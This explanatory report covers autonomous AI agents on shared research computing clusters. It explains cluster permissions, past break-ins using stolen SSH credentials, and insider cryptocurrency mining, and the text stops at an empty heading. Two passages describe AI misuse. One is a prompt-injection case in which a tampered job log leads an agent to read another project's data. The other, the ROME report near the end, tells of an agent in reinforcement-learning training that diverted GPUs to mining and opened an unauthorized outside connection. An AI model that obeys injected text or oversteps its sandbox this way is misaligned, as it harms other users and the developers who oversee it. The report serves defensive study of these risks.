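# Risks of autonomous AI agents on shared research computing clusters

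## What is a research computing cluster, and what can an ordinary user do on it?

A research computing cluster is a set of linked computers that a university or national laboratory runs as one shared machine. Researchers use clusters for work that would take far too long on a desktop computer, such as simulating a molecule or training a machine-learning model. A computing center runs the cluster, sets its rules and gives each researcher an account. Harvard's cluster, a large one, has more than 1,740 computers, with 122,000 processor cores and 2,000 GPUs, the chips that do most machine-learning work, according to *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026; HPC stands for high-performance computing). Between July 7 and August 1, 2026, 1,611 people submitted about 7.1 million pieces of work to it.

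About a fifth of the users in that study were running AI agents, programs in which a language model issues commands, reads the results and chooses what to do next. Clusters have long given ordinary users a good deal of freedom, and most of their rules were written for people working at human speed. An agent has the same freedom because it runs under the user's account, but no person types each command.

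### One job, from login to result

Suppose a biologist wants to predict the shapes of several hundred proteins. She connects to the cluster from her laptop over SSH, the standard way to open a command line on a remote computer. She logs in with an SSH key, a file on the laptop that she uses instead of a password. Anyone who copies the file can log in as her unless she has locked it with a passphrase, and people often skip that step. A guide for users of RCAC, Purdue University's computing center, suggests leaving the passphrase empty "for simplicity". NERSC, a US national computing center in California, limits the damage from a copied key by having users generate keys that expire after about 24 hours, according to its *Getting started with Claude Code on Perlmutter* (Perlmutter is its main cluster).

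She connects to a login node, one of a handful of entry computers that all users share. There she edits scripts, compiles code and prepares her data. She is not allowed to run the predictions there, because a heavy program slows the machine for everyone on it, and RCAC's *On the Cluster (Login Nodes)* forbids anything beyond the smallest test.

A user runs her main computations as jobs. Each job consists of a script and a request for a number of cores, an amount of memory, sometimes GPUs, and a time limit. She submits it to the scheduler, the program that queues everyone's jobs and decides when and where they run. Many clusters use a scheduler called Slurm. Her job crashes or runs out of time if she requests too little, while requesting too much leaves less room for other people's jobs.

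Her place in the queue depends on more than when she arrived. Most schedulers apply some form of fair-share, which lowers the priority of those who have used a lot recently. Arizona State University publishes its formula in ASU's *Slurm Fairshare Score*. The scheduler multiplies a job's base priority by

F = 2^(−U / 10,000)

where U is the user's recent consumption in core-hour equivalents (one core running for one hour, with other resources converted to the same unit). A user who consumes 20,000 today drops to a score of 0.25. The scheduler also forgets past use, with a half-life of one week, so after a week without jobs those 20,000 count as 10,000 and the score is back to 0.5. Other centers keep the tally by research group. At Caltech, Caltech's *Fairshare & Job Priority* explains, all members of a group draw on one pool of priority, and one busy member can push back the jobs of the rest.

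When the biologist's turn comes, the scheduler assigns her job to one or more compute nodes, the computers that do the calculation. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) points out that schedulers put jobs from several users on the same node by default. Sharing keeps the hardware busy, but if one job exhausts the memory and the node fails, every job on it fails.

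The job reads the protein sequences from a shared filesystem, storage that all the nodes can access at once, and writes its results there, so she doesn't have to copy files between machines. She typically has a home directory, a large "scratch" area from which the center deletes old files, and a project directory that she shares with her group. When the job finishes, she reads the output from the login node. If the job failed, she opens the log, changes a line and submits again, perhaps many times in a week. Researchers hand this cycle of fixing and resubmitting to an agent more readily than any other part of the work.

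### What an ordinary account allows

The biologist needed only user-level access for all of this, meaning the permissions of an ordinary account. Those permissions allow more than the term suggests.

Each file on the cluster has permissions for its owner, for a group and for everyone else. A researcher who belongs to several projects can read the data of all of them at any time. She can usually write to her groups' storage too, so she can overwrite or delete a colleague's work. Mistakes in the permission settings can give her access to still more files. CARC, the University of Southern California's computing center, warns in *AI Coding Agents* of destructive commands against another group's directory that the file permissions would have allowed. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) write in *High-Performance Computing Security*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, that file permissions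 and the operating system's own enforcement are often the only barriers between users. Users may be unable to recover lost data, because many centers do not back up user files by default.

She can also submit jobs against her group's allocation, the computing time the center has granted the project, and she can install and run nearly any software in her own directories without asking anyone. Many systems keep the default settings, which let any user list other users' running programs and queued jobs. A job's entry may include its owner's name, the command and the directory it runs in.

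Finally, she can open outgoing network connections. Login nodes can generally reach the internet because researchers need to download datasets and code. Access from compute nodes varies more. Compute nodes at Harvard's Kempner Institute, an AI research institute, have outbound access, according to the institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*. An agent needs such a connection if its model runs on a commercial provider's servers.

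She does not have root, the administrator account, which can read and change everything on a computer. Gaining root, or other rights that her account was not given, is called privilege escalation and usually requires a software flaw. The consequences can be much greater on a cluster than on a single machine. The storage system typically relies on each node's operating system to enforce file permissions, and Guo and colleagues warn that root on one compute node may therefore amount to root on all of them, depending on how the center has configured the cluster.

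### Why centers leave so much open

A computing center has less control over its users and their software than an office IT department, which can limit staff to a short list of approved programs and serves a single employer. The center's users often come from several institutions with different rules to work on common data. Nearly all of them write code, though few are programmers by training. Prout and colleagues doubt that centers could ever make that code safe, because much of it is a first draft and universities get a new class of students every fall. Sean Peisert, in slides on the NIST website, adds that many publicly funded US systems are "extremely open", with international collaborations, so a center cannot simply cut its cluster off from outside networks.

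The other reason is speed, which a computing center exists to deliver. Prout and colleagues cite figures showing that the fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that became public in 2018, reduce performance by 15 to 40 percent. Guo and colleagues observe that users may value security only as far as it does not slow their research.

At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Prout and colleagues hide each cluster user's programs and jobs from other users, assign each compute node to one user at a time, and allow file sharing only through project groups that a designated person approves. They argue that many such measures do not reduce performance. Some of the openness on other clusters, especially letting users see each other's programs and jobs, looks more like an old default than something research needs.

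A commercial cloud, by contrast, assumes that its customers are strangers to one another, so the provider keeps them apart and charges each for what it uses. If a customer's program runs out of control over a weekend, the customer gets the bill. A cluster has a fixed size, and its users often pay nothing. At Arizona State, for example, computing is free to faculty, students and their collaborators. Time limits and quotas cap the waste, but other users bear most of what remains by waiting longer in the queue.

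### What an agent is, and how it reaches a cluster

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that runs the model's commands and applies permission rules. Computing centers most often mention two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model and harness work together. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, such as one that runs a command. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single user request.

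If the biologist asks an agent to find out why her job failed, the agent might fetch the log in the first round and the script in the next, then correct the memory request and resubmit the job in a later one. The model itself usually runs outside the cluster. CARC explains that on USC's clusters, the harness runs under the user's account, the model runs in the provider's cloud, and each step sends out whatever file contents, command output and error messages the model needs to see.

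Researchers connect agents to clusters in three ways. The simplest is to start the harness on a login node, which has access to the files and the scheduler. NERSC permits this in most cases, provided the agent runs only small programs there. Purdue also permits it, because the harness is a light program that mostly waits for the network. Other centers forbid it. MIT CSAIL runs a script that looks for agents on its Slurm login nodes and kills them, according to its *Agentic Coding Best Practices*.

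A researcher can instead run the harness inside a job, on a compute node. The Kempner Institute requires this and recommends requesting few resources and no GPU, because the agent needs little computing power to send requests to its model. The researcher can work with the agent interactively or leave it to run unattended. Either way, the agent stops when the job reaches its time limit, but any jobs it has submitted are separate and have their own limits.

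The harness can also stay on the researcher's own computer and send commands to the cluster over SSH. Purdue recommends this setup in RCAC's *Running Agents*, since it requires no new credentials and no installation on the cluster. Duke University's *Access via AI Agents* cautions that the commands run on a shared login node unless the user configures the connection to redirect them into a job. NERSC, however, advises against this setup because the agent appears on the cluster as the user and bypasses the safeguards installed there.

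An agent has its user's permissions whichever route it takes to the cluster. NERSC tells its users that agents "have the same permissions that you do", and FASRC, which runs Harvard's cluster, reminds account holders that agents run with their privileges and that account holders are responsible for the results. RCAC says a local agent has the access that the user has over SSH "and nothing more". This is accurate, but that access covers everything in the biologist's account, including projects unrelated to the task. A harness can narrow it. In the mode that NERSC recommends, the agent can change files only inside a working directory, but it can still read everything the user can. The cluster does not normally record whether a command came from a person or an agent, so Zheng and colleagues had to trace which program had started each command to tell them apart.

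### Mistakes, hijacked agents and attackers

An agent can do damage without anyone intending it, by carrying out a researcher's legitimate task badly. Zheng and colleagues recorded agents that ran computations directly on login nodes, and a server that opened the cluster to the public internet without a password. CARC worries that an agent could delete the wrong directory. A researcher who reads each command before it runs may catch such mistakes.

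A hijacked agent also belongs to a legitimate user, but it has begun to follow someone else's instructions. This happens through prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly treats text in a file, a web page or a tool's output as an instruction. The loop makes this possible because the harness puts what it reads into the same prompt as the user's request. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a user who belongs to projects A and B and asks an agent to diagnose a failed job in project A. A log that someone has tampered with leads the agent to read project B's data. The attacker only needs a way to influence something the agent will read, without root access or a stolen password, and the activity looks ordinary because the user belongs to both projects. The paper defines the problem and shows that a hijacking would be hard to see, but it reports no attack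 success rates.

In the remaining case, an attacker runs the agent. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, treat this as the lesser danger on a cluster because, they argue, login checks stop agents without valid credentials and permissions restrain the others. But an attacker with a copy of the biologist's SSH key can pass the login check and give an agent all of her permissions. The biologist is not there to question an odd command, and if the harness runs on the attacker's own computer, the attacker sets its permission rules.

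## How have academic clusters been broken into?

Intruders logged in to clusters with other people's passwords and keys long before AI agents existed. Investigators have published enough about three series of break-ins to trace the intruders from site to site. One affected US research centers in 2004, another took machines offline across Europe in May 2020, and the third involved Kobalos, malware that the security company ESET found on research clusters and described in 2021.

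### Stanford, San Diego and TeraGrid in 2004

In the spring of 2004 an attacker broke into shared computers at Stanford University and many other research institutions. Stanford's *Multiple UNIX compromises on campus* (2004), an alert to the people who ran those computers, reports that the attacker usually began with an ordinary account, after cracking its password or capturing it on another machine. If the computer lacked recent security updates, the attacker used a publicly known flaw to gain root access, then replaced the SSH programs with altered copies that recorded the usernames, passwords and keys of anyone who used them. On up-to-date computers the attacker kept to the ordinary account and used it to crack more passwords. The cracking slowed the machines, and some users complained. Others noticed that the "last login" on their screen was not their own.

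The San Diego Supercomputer Center had been hearing about similar break-ins since December 2003 when it discovered its own in late March 2004. *tempting fate*, a 2005 account by Abe Singer, a security researcher at the center, describes the break-in and lists the center's mistakes. Singer received an automatic email reporting that a colleague had tried and failed to use administrator rights, but the colleague had not tried. The logs showed that a researcher's account had logged in from a partner institution, and again within a minute from a home internet connection in the Pacific Northwest. The intruder had then used the account to try one machine after another across the center. The intruder had captured the researcher's password at the partner institution, whose staff confirmed a break-in there a couple of hours after Singer called them.

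Singer is fairly sure that the intruder gained root through a flaw for which administrators had already installed a fix. The fix had not taken effect because they had not restarted the machine. They rebuilt that machine, but within days the intruder had root on other machines that still needed an update or a restart. From one of them he sent an insulting email to every address he could find at the center and at the University of California, San Diego. A spokesperson then told the press that the intruder had reached only outlying systems. The day after the article came out, he gained root on the login node of a supercomputer, quoted the article to everyone logged in, and shut the node down.

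The intruder gained root on eight of the center's several hundred computers and did further damage through the shared storage. A misconfigured file server let ordinary users read and change other users' files. He used this flaw to copy Singer's email, which turned up at another university, and to plant SSH keys in people's accounts. The center took weeks to work out how he was doing it. Before it could fix the server, he erased a couple of home directories, and the center took itself off the internet.

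The San Diego Supercomputer Center had automated the reinstallation of its computers, so each took less than two hours, but it had to change the passwords of several thousand users. According to the center's *SDSC Statement on Recent Widespread Cyber Attacks* (April 8, 2004), the intruder had access over four days and caused "no major interruptions in service". This is hard to reconcile with Singer's account, in which a supercomputer was shut down and a whole center went offline, though some of these events may have happened after the statement.

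San Diego belonged to TeraGrid, a network of US supercomputing centers that shared their users and much of their software. The intruder targeted login nodes across the network to alter the SSH program there. Barlow and Sharma handled security at another TeraGrid site, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. Their paper, *Unique Challenges for Incident Response in a Grid Environment* (2007), gives several reasons for the intruder's success. The centers generally trusted their users and were lax about fixing flaws that only someone already logged in could exploit. The intruder also made good use of accounts that worked at several sites, and he always checked the record that an account normally keeps of the computers its owner has connected to. He was very persistent and used few automated tools.

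Investigators traced the wave of break-ins to a 16-year-old in Uppsala, Sweden, who used the name Stakkato. Leif Nixon, who has investigated break-ins at Nordic research sites, puts the total at more than 1,000 sites over 18 months, with damage worth millions (*Our Current Threat Environment*, 2013). According to Nixon, a court convicted the teenager of six intrusions, suspended the sentence because of his age, and ordered him to pay a few tens of thousands of euros in damages.

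The courts dealt with only a small part of these break-ins. A 2009 US indictment concerned the network company Cisco and NASA (U.S. Department of Justice, *Swedish National Charged with Hacking and Theft of Trade Secrets*). One of the NASA systems belonged to its supercomputing division (The Register, *Sweden to prosecute alleged Cisco, NASA hacker*, 2010). An earlier conviction concerned Swedish universities (SC Media, *U.S. indicts NASA hacker*). As these sources describe them, neither case covered San Diego or TeraGrid as a whole, so the link to those break-ins comes from the investigators' work, not a verdict.

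### Transitive trust

The San Diego center ran without firewalls, and the security expert Marcus Ranum teased Singer about it after the attacks. When Singer explained how the intruder had got in, Ranum blamed transitive trust, which he described as a recurring problem.

San Diego trusted a researcher with a password, and the researcher used it on a computer at another institution. San Diego was then also depending on that institution's administrators, whose work it could not check. Trust is transitive in this sense when relying on one party means, in practice, relying on everyone that party relies on. An intruder can therefore reach a cluster through the least secure site its users log in from, and can reach that site through others in the same way. Because most of San Diego's users worked at other institutions, Singer argues, a firewall would have had to let their SSH connections through.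 The intruder also connected over SSH, often from the same outside computers.

An intrusion at the University of Oslo in 2011 was one of a series of break-ins that spread through a scientific community whose members had accounts on one another's machines. One night in June, someone gained root on two login nodes of Titan, the university's cluster, within about three hours. Three weeks later, the intruder gained root on the node that managed the cluster. Nixon's best guess is that the intruder used a flaw that had been public since the previous year. He traced the likely point of entry to the account of a user from a European astrophysics facility, where intruders had root on many machines in the department network and on others at the experiment site. He eventually found compromised systems at three or four large astrophysics sites around the world, but could trace the break-ins no further.

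One-time passwords do not necessarily keep intruders out of a cluster. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California spent three years moving about 1,000 users to these passwords, which stop working after one use. In October 2010 an intruder still took over a cluster that required them. Krous and Sharma (2011), in *Credential wars*, traced the attack to a university computer from which a user had opened a long-running session on the cluster. The intruder had root access to that computer and could add commands to the open session without a password, because the user had already logged in.

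### The shutdowns of May 2020

On May 11, 2020, the University of Edinburgh took ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer, offline because of what it called "a security exploitation on the Archer login nodes", Infosecurity Magazine reported. The university had to replace every password and SSH key. In the same week, the Leibniz computing center in Bavaria disconnected a cluster from the internet, Jülich shut down three systems, and Dresden shut down one, according to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*. The Swiss national center suspended all outside access. ESET's *European supercomputers hacked to mine cryptocurrency* (2020) cites press reports that as many as nine German supercomputers were affected.

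Even unaffected centers had to act, because their users had accounts elsewhere. RWTH Aachen reported no sign of trouble on its own cluster, but still told anyone who also used an affected center to change the passwords and keys stored there (*Statement on attacks on high-performance computing systems*, 2020).

*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) describes almost hour by hour the University of Bath's response to an attack, which Davenport led. Bath had a small cluster, Balena, with 3,000 cores and 400 users, half of them students. News of trouble at ARCHER arrived late on May 11. By the next night, staff had found that intruders had come in through a user's account. On the afternoon of May 13, they concluded that the cluster was compromised and took it offline for nine days. Users who had been active during the attack had to change their main university password, which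 they also used for Balena, just before a period of online exams. Davenport told the university's leadership at the time that the attackers had come by "leapfrogging from other HPC centres where our users also had accounts". He believed they had broken into systems in Germany before the UK and had probably entered the UK through ARCHER.

SSH keys made this leapfrogging easy. A researcher who often moves data between two clusters may keep a key for one in her home directory on the other. If the key has no passphrase, an intruder with root access there can use it immediately. Davenport points out that a center cannot tell whether a user has protected a key with a passphrase, or even which computers it is stored on. His team hesitated to disable all keys because doing so would cause users trouble.

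Early reports presented the whole wave as an attempt to mine cryptocurrency, that is, to use computers' processors to earn digital money. They relied mainly on a notice published on May 15 by EGI CSIRT, the security team of EGI, a European federation of research computing centers. According to the notice, a malicious group was attacking academic data centers "for CPU mining purposes" (quoted in The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners*, 2020). The attacker was "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). The notice covered two incidents, which EGI's team said "may or may not be correlated" (quoted in SecurityWeek). Five days later, EGI (2020) was more cautious. It reported that attackers had hit many facilities, "in some instances" with mining malware, and that there was no evidence so far that the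 federation's own data centers were among them.

EGI's team and staff at Bath both found stolen credentials, so that part of the account is well established. Cryptocurrency mining explains only some of the attacks. The University of Edinburgh told The Block that reports of mining in the ARCHER attack were "incorrect", and Davenport suspects that the mining may have been camouflage. The teams that handled the incidents later distinguished the mining attacks from a more widespread campaign whose purpose nobody identified.

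*Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020), by the British firm Cado Security, goes further than EGI in suggesting that one group was probably behind both incidents. It cites circumstantial evidence. In both incidents, the attackers logged in from the same compromised computer at a university in Kraków at around the same time. Cado also found that a server collecting the mining proceeds had once used the same security certificate as a machine at a Chinese research network, and that machine was involved in both incidents. HotHardware's *Supercomputers Across The EU Are Being Targeted By Hackers To Mine Cryptocurrency* reports that Cado acknowledged there was no official confirmation that a single group was responsible.

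Cado had much less evidence for its other point, about how the attackers gained root. It quoted a comment on the website Slashdot from someone who claimed to work at a UK center and wrote that the attackers were "possibly" using a particular flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* left out the "possibly" and attributed the claim to Cado. Bath put Balena back into service without knowing which flaw the attackers had used. Davenport wrote in June 2026 that people without access to classified information still don't know. He thinks it was probably one for which no fix existed. Even when fixes existed, Balena was slow to receive them. A job could run for a week, so the center had to wait at least that long to empty the machine, and it installed updates about once a year.

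### Kobalos

ESET researchers found the earliest of these campaigns while studying an unusual piece of malware. *A Wild Kobalos Appears* (M.Léveillé and Sanmillan, 2021) describes it as a backdoor, a hidden way back into a computer that an intruder has already taken over. Its operators could read and change files, run commands, and hide where they were connecting from by passing their connections through one infected machine to another. The earliest activity confirmed by a victim dates from late 2019, and the operators remained active throughout 2020.

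ESET scanned the internet for infected machines and found only tens of them, whereas a similar earlier backdoor had infected tens of thousands. The victims included research clusters and university networks in Europe, a large internet provider in Asia and a security software company in North America. One of the clusters had nearly a petabyte of storage. M.Léveillé and Sanmillan conclude that the operators almost certainly chose their targets.

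On most of the infected machines that M.Léveillé and Sanmillan examined, the operators had also replaced the SSH program with one that recorded the username, password and destination whenever someone connected to another computer. A student who logged in to a second university from an infected cluster would have given the operators a working account there. The researchers think this is one way Kobalos spread, and that it may explain why so many academic networks were among the victims. They have no direct evidence of how the operators first gained root, but some victims were running old or unpatched software, so a known flaw seems more likely than a secret one.

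ESET could not establish what Kobalos was for. The backdoor accepted only general commands, which would suit either espionage or theft. Administrators found no other malware on the machines except the password recorder, and the researchers had no recordings of the operators' activity. ESET (2021) also reports that nobody could link Kobalos to cryptocurrency mining. Most of the research clusters had kept too little information for a thorough investigation, particularly for tracing who had done what. The operators could have read everything on the infected machines, but with so little information, nobody knows what they took.

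ESET worked on the case with the security team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The team had helped handle the break-ins at research sites. The organizations involved counted three campaigns against research clusters between late 2019 and mid-2020: Kobalos, the mining attacks, and the widespread campaign with no known purpose. The attackers' tools and skill differed between campaigns, but some of the same internet addresses turned up in more than one. After many months, M.Léveillé and Sanmillan could not tell whether the campaigns were connected, so Cado's theory of a single group is neither confirmed nor refuted.

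### How typical are these cases?

Krous and Sharma describe the theft of SSH credentials as a cycle. The attacker logs in as a legitimate user, exploits a flaw to gain root, collects the credentials of other people who use the machine, and tries them on other systems. On a login node that hundreds of people share, one stolen account can give the attacker hundreds more. An incident at NCSA in 2008 followed the same pattern. Colyer (2016) describes it in *Preemptive intrusion detection*, drawing on a study by Cao and colleagues. The attackers entered a login node with a stolen account, gained root through a kernel flaw, and altered the SSH server to record the credentials of everyone who logged in afterward.

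The evidence is stronger for some steps in this cycle than for others. Attackers certainly used stolen accounts in 2004 and 2020, and probably did in the Kobalos attacks. They clearly used known flaws to gain root at Stanford and probably did at San Diego and Oslo, but the 2020 attackers may have had a flaw that nobody could have patched. Attackers certainly captured other users' credentials in 2004 and in the Kobalos attacks, while those in 2020 seem to have relied more on keys they found in users' directories.

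Security staff have long said that attackers most often get in through stolen accounts. Nixon wrote in 2013 that stolen or weak SSH credentials were behind 90 percent of incidents in his community, and that attackers almost always gained root through flaws that already had fixes or with stolen root passwords. He gives no tally, so the figure is best read as an experienced investigator's estimate. Barlow and Sharma called compromised user accounts the most common problem on the grid so far. *Cloud Penetration Testing* (2013) reports, secondhand, that the same was true at NERSC.

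NCSA kept the most detailed records, but they are harder to interpret. Cao and colleagues used 116 incidents from 2008 to 2013, which Colyer says included credential theft, outside attacks on software, and computers misused to send spam. A report on a related project, available on Grantome, covers the same center and years and draws on 24 incidents in which the intruder posed as a legitimate user. Twenty-four is about a fifth of 116, far below Nixon's 90 percent, but the researchers picked the 24 to test a detection method and may not have included every such case. NCSA was also monitoring far more than its clusters. *Analysis of Credential Stealing Attacks in an Open Networked Environment* puts the number of monitored machines at 5,000.

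All such counts leave out intruders nobody noticed, and an intruder who logs in with a valid password is easy to miss. When Cao and colleagues ran their detection software on NCSA's records, it found six malicious users the center's analysts had overlooked.

Most incidents were also much smaller than the famous ones. Barlow and Sharma report that intruders used stolen accounts to scan other networks, send spam and flood other computers with traffic. They add that things could get much worse if the organization had vulnerable systems. San Diego still saw an occasional stolen account after 2004, but by early 2005 it had found no further case of an intruder gaining root access. The three cases probably began like most other incidents but went unusually far.

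In one incident that Barlow and Sharma describe, an intruder took over a network administrator's desktop computer and used it to reach a machine that monitored TeraGrid traffic, where he captured passwords. He then posed as the administrator in instant messages and tried to talk the administrator's colleagues into giving him root access on a login node.

The most recent of these counts dates from 2013, and some centers have since made stolen credentials less useful, as NERSC has with its short-lived keys. The events of 2020 suggest that many others had not. Nixon concluded in 2013 that the main threat was "a sixteen-year-old kid using tactics from the previous decade". He was referring to both the Uppsala case and a series of break-ins from Poland to Japan that ended with the capture of a Dutch 16-year-old. The operators of Kobalos were clearly more skilled, but the TeraGrid intruder got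 far through persistence, working mostly by hand. Most of the attacks in NCSA's records took between one and three days, and an agent could probably carry them out faster.

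## How have valid accounts been used to take computing power?

Before attackers stole accounts to mine cryptocurrency on European clusters in 2020, some researchers and staff had used their own access to mine on publicly funded machines. The institution pays for a cluster's hardware and electricity, which miners working at home have to pay for themselves. In The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation*, a student who had mined bitcoins said it would take "quite some time" to turn a profit with personal equipment, but a miner on a university's network would have few overhead costs, if any.

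### Three miners with legitimate access

The most expensive of the three cases involved supercomputers funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF) at two US universities. According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2014), a researcher used more than $150,000 worth of computing to generate bitcoins worth between $8,000 and $10,000. He connected remotely and may have tried to hide what he was doing, in one case by going through a site in Europe. He said he had been testing the machines, but neither university had authorized this. He lost access to every NSF-funded supercomputer. On the inspector general's recommendation, the NSF also suspended him government-wide, which barred him from new federal grants and contracts during the suspension. The inspector general's office learned of the mining from reports it received, but does not say how anyone first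 noticed it.

In early 2014, a member of Harvard University with access to its research computing used a cluster called Odyssey to mine dogecoin, a currency similar to bitcoin. Odyssey had 14,000 cores, according to insideHPC's *Harvard Supercomputer Highjacked to Mine Cryptocurrency* (2014). James Cuff, the assistant dean in charge of research computing, told users in an email that the operation had been "consuming significant resources in order to participate in a mining contest". The miner, whom Harvard did not name, permanently lost access to all of the university's research computing facilities.

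Cuff's email, as quoted in The Harvard Crimson, includes no figure for the computing used or the money earned. A postdoctoral researcher who invested in dogecoin guessed that several days of mining on Odyssey could have earned hundreds of dollars, perhaps thousands. Cuff and his colleagues declined to discuss the incident with the newspaper, so it is not clear how they found the operation.

The Australian case went to court. In January 2018, CSIRO, the national science agency, hired a contractor for data archiving and software support, work that required access to its supercomputers. Within weeks he was using two of them to mine the cryptocurrencies ether and monero, CoinDesk (2020) reported, citing The Sydney Morning Herald. CSIRO noticed that something was seriously impairing its systems and called the police, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful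 cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020). The police estimated that he had mined about A$9,400 and had cost CSIRO at least A$76,000. They said the mining had taken capacity away from medical research, climate modeling and the analysis of pulsar data.

The contractor pleaded guilty to altering data on the systems without authorization, and in September 2020 the court gave him a 15-month sentence to serve in the community, including 300 hours of community service. That offense is different from running an unsuitable job, and he was not quite an ordinary user because he supported the systems he misused.

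In both cases with known figures, the mining used computing worth far more than the coins it produced. The NSF case used at least $15 of computing for every dollar of bitcoin, and the ratio at CSIRO was about eight to one. The difference between the two ratios means little because the institutions may have priced their computing differently. Anyone who had paid those prices would have lost most of the money, so the mining made sense only because someone else was paying. Much of the overall loss is research that runs later or not at all.

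### Why centers find it hard to see

The CSIRO case is the only one in which the published accounts explain why anyone noticed the mining, and there it had visibly damaged the service. A miner who took less computing power might have continued for longer. These cases are therefore little evidence of how often account holders mine.

All three were entitled to log in. The scheduler does not block mining, because it checks whether a user may run jobs and whether the cores, memory, GPUs and hours requested are within the limits, but not what the program calculates. A mining program that requests four GPUs for two days waits in the queue and starts like any other job of that size.

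Job records are not much more informative. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025), a paper on identifying the software that runs on the European supercomputer LUMI, reports that operators generally know little about a program beyond the job's name and the program's file name. Users can set both to whatever they like. For a Python program, the file name identifies only Python itself. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) adds that job logs usually record only the application's name, which can be as uninformative as "a.out", the default that many compilers assign. Clusters also report how much processor time and memory each job used, but many different programs can produce the same totals, and more detailed measurements would slow the machine.

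Copos and Peisert explain that applicants to open scientific systems go through a formal process in which they list the programs they expect to use and accept a user agreement. Checking that they follow the agreement would require analyzing their code, which is laborious and often inconclusive. An unfamiliar program is not suspicious in itself, since nearly all users write code. Copos and Peisert cite studies in which 10 to 50 applications account for 60 to 80 percent of a cluster's work, but misuse could still go unnoticed in the remaining 20 to 40 percent.

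Heavy use is also weak evidence of misuse. Guo's (2024) slides on cluster security, *NIST HPC Security Working Group*, list programs that do not serve a cluster's mission alongside accidental misconfiguration and bugs in users' own software. Any of these can consume extreme amounts of computing power, so a center that sees a spike still has to find out whether the cause is cryptocurrency mining or a beginner's mistake.

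Much of this happens because centers prioritize speed. Zou (2020), in conference slides on illicit computing, argues that clusters protect their login nodes but do little or no auditing of the compute nodes or their network traffic. Tools that monitor only CPUs also miss work on GPUs. The *Resource Hijacking* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack methods, states that preventive controls do not easily stop this kind of misuse because it relies on features the system is supposed to have.

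Researchers have therefore looked for signs that do not depend on what users declare. Copos and Peisert used a single sensor to measure the electricity consumed by a rack of 36 compute nodes at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They ran 12 test programs 50 times each and trained a classifier to recognize each program's pattern. For some programs, 97 percent of the classifier's identifications were correct (precision), and it caught 95 percent of the runs (recall). A center could use such a method to flag jobs that match no known pattern, but the test programs imitated scientific software and none was a miner. Copos and Peisert also did not consider users who try to avoid detection.

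Jakobsche and colleagues compare program files by similarity, so that a renamed or slightly altered copy of a known program still matches the original. They tried this on LUMI with 12 volunteers, who ran about 13,400 jobs. A miner would be unlikely to volunteer, so a center would have to monitor everyone. RWTH Aachen's *Misuse*, a short technical note, suggests counting certain processor instructions that miners use heavily and most scientific programs do not, but warns that some legitimate software may trigger false alarms.

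### The ROME report

In all three cases a person chose to mine, but *Let It Flow* (2025) reports mining that nobody had asked for. The paper describes how a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba developed ROME, an agent model. The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task by running commands, software scores the result, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The attempts were supposed to stay inside sandboxes, which limit the files, network and programs an agent can reach. The team used more than a million recorded attempts in training, far too many for people to follow command by command.

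Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from servers used to train an AI agent. The traffic included attempts to reach internal systems and activity that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first assumed it was an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured network or a break-in, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. They then compared the times of the alerts with their own records and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code. They write that the logs of those episodes show the agent itself started the steps that led to the traffic.

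The developers concluded that the agent had diverted GPUs from training to mining, which raised their costs and exposed them to legal trouble. It had also opened an unauthorized connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer. Neither action was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them. The paper calls the events "instrumental side effects" of letting a model use tools during reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests that mining was a means to some end, but the developers do not explain how it could have helped with any task.

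The ROME team responded mainly with more training. They sorted the unsafe behavior in their logs into three groups: harmful actions, failures to keep within set limits, and failures of honesty or transparency. They then built practice tasks with hidden hazards, such as a code-editing job in which changing a protected system file looks like a shortcut, and used them to produce examples of safe solutions for ROME to learn from. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that the team had also imposed tighter restrictions. The paper's account of the incident does not mention these restrictions and gives no measurements showing that the mining stopped.

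The developers give no dates and do not say how many GPUs the agent diverted or for how long. They also do not name the currency, the sum or who would have received the money. The paper describes controls on each sandbox's network access but does not explain how the traffic got past them, and it does not reproduce any of the logs. Axios asked the team and Alibaba for comment and got no immediate reply.

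It is uncertain which model did the mining. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) attributes it to ROME. The developers' conclusion, which refers to reinforcement learning, supports that reading. But their paper describes the incident in a part about preparing training data, and one of the several language models they used to produce that data could have been responsible.

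A LessWrong commenter, replying to sfv in *sfv's shortform*, suggested a more ordinary explanation, that the agent might have installed a malicious software package that let an outsider do the mining. The commenter thought that what the developers saw would be more useful to an outside attacker than to an agent already running inside the company's cloud. The match between the alerts and the agent's activity does not rule this out, because an agent also installs packages by running commands. The developers say that they read the logs and saw the agent take the initiative, and they were far better placed to judge than anyone outside. Without the logs, though, others cannot check whether the agent set out to mine or ran something whose effects it had not foreseen.

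### From a company's cloud to a university cluster

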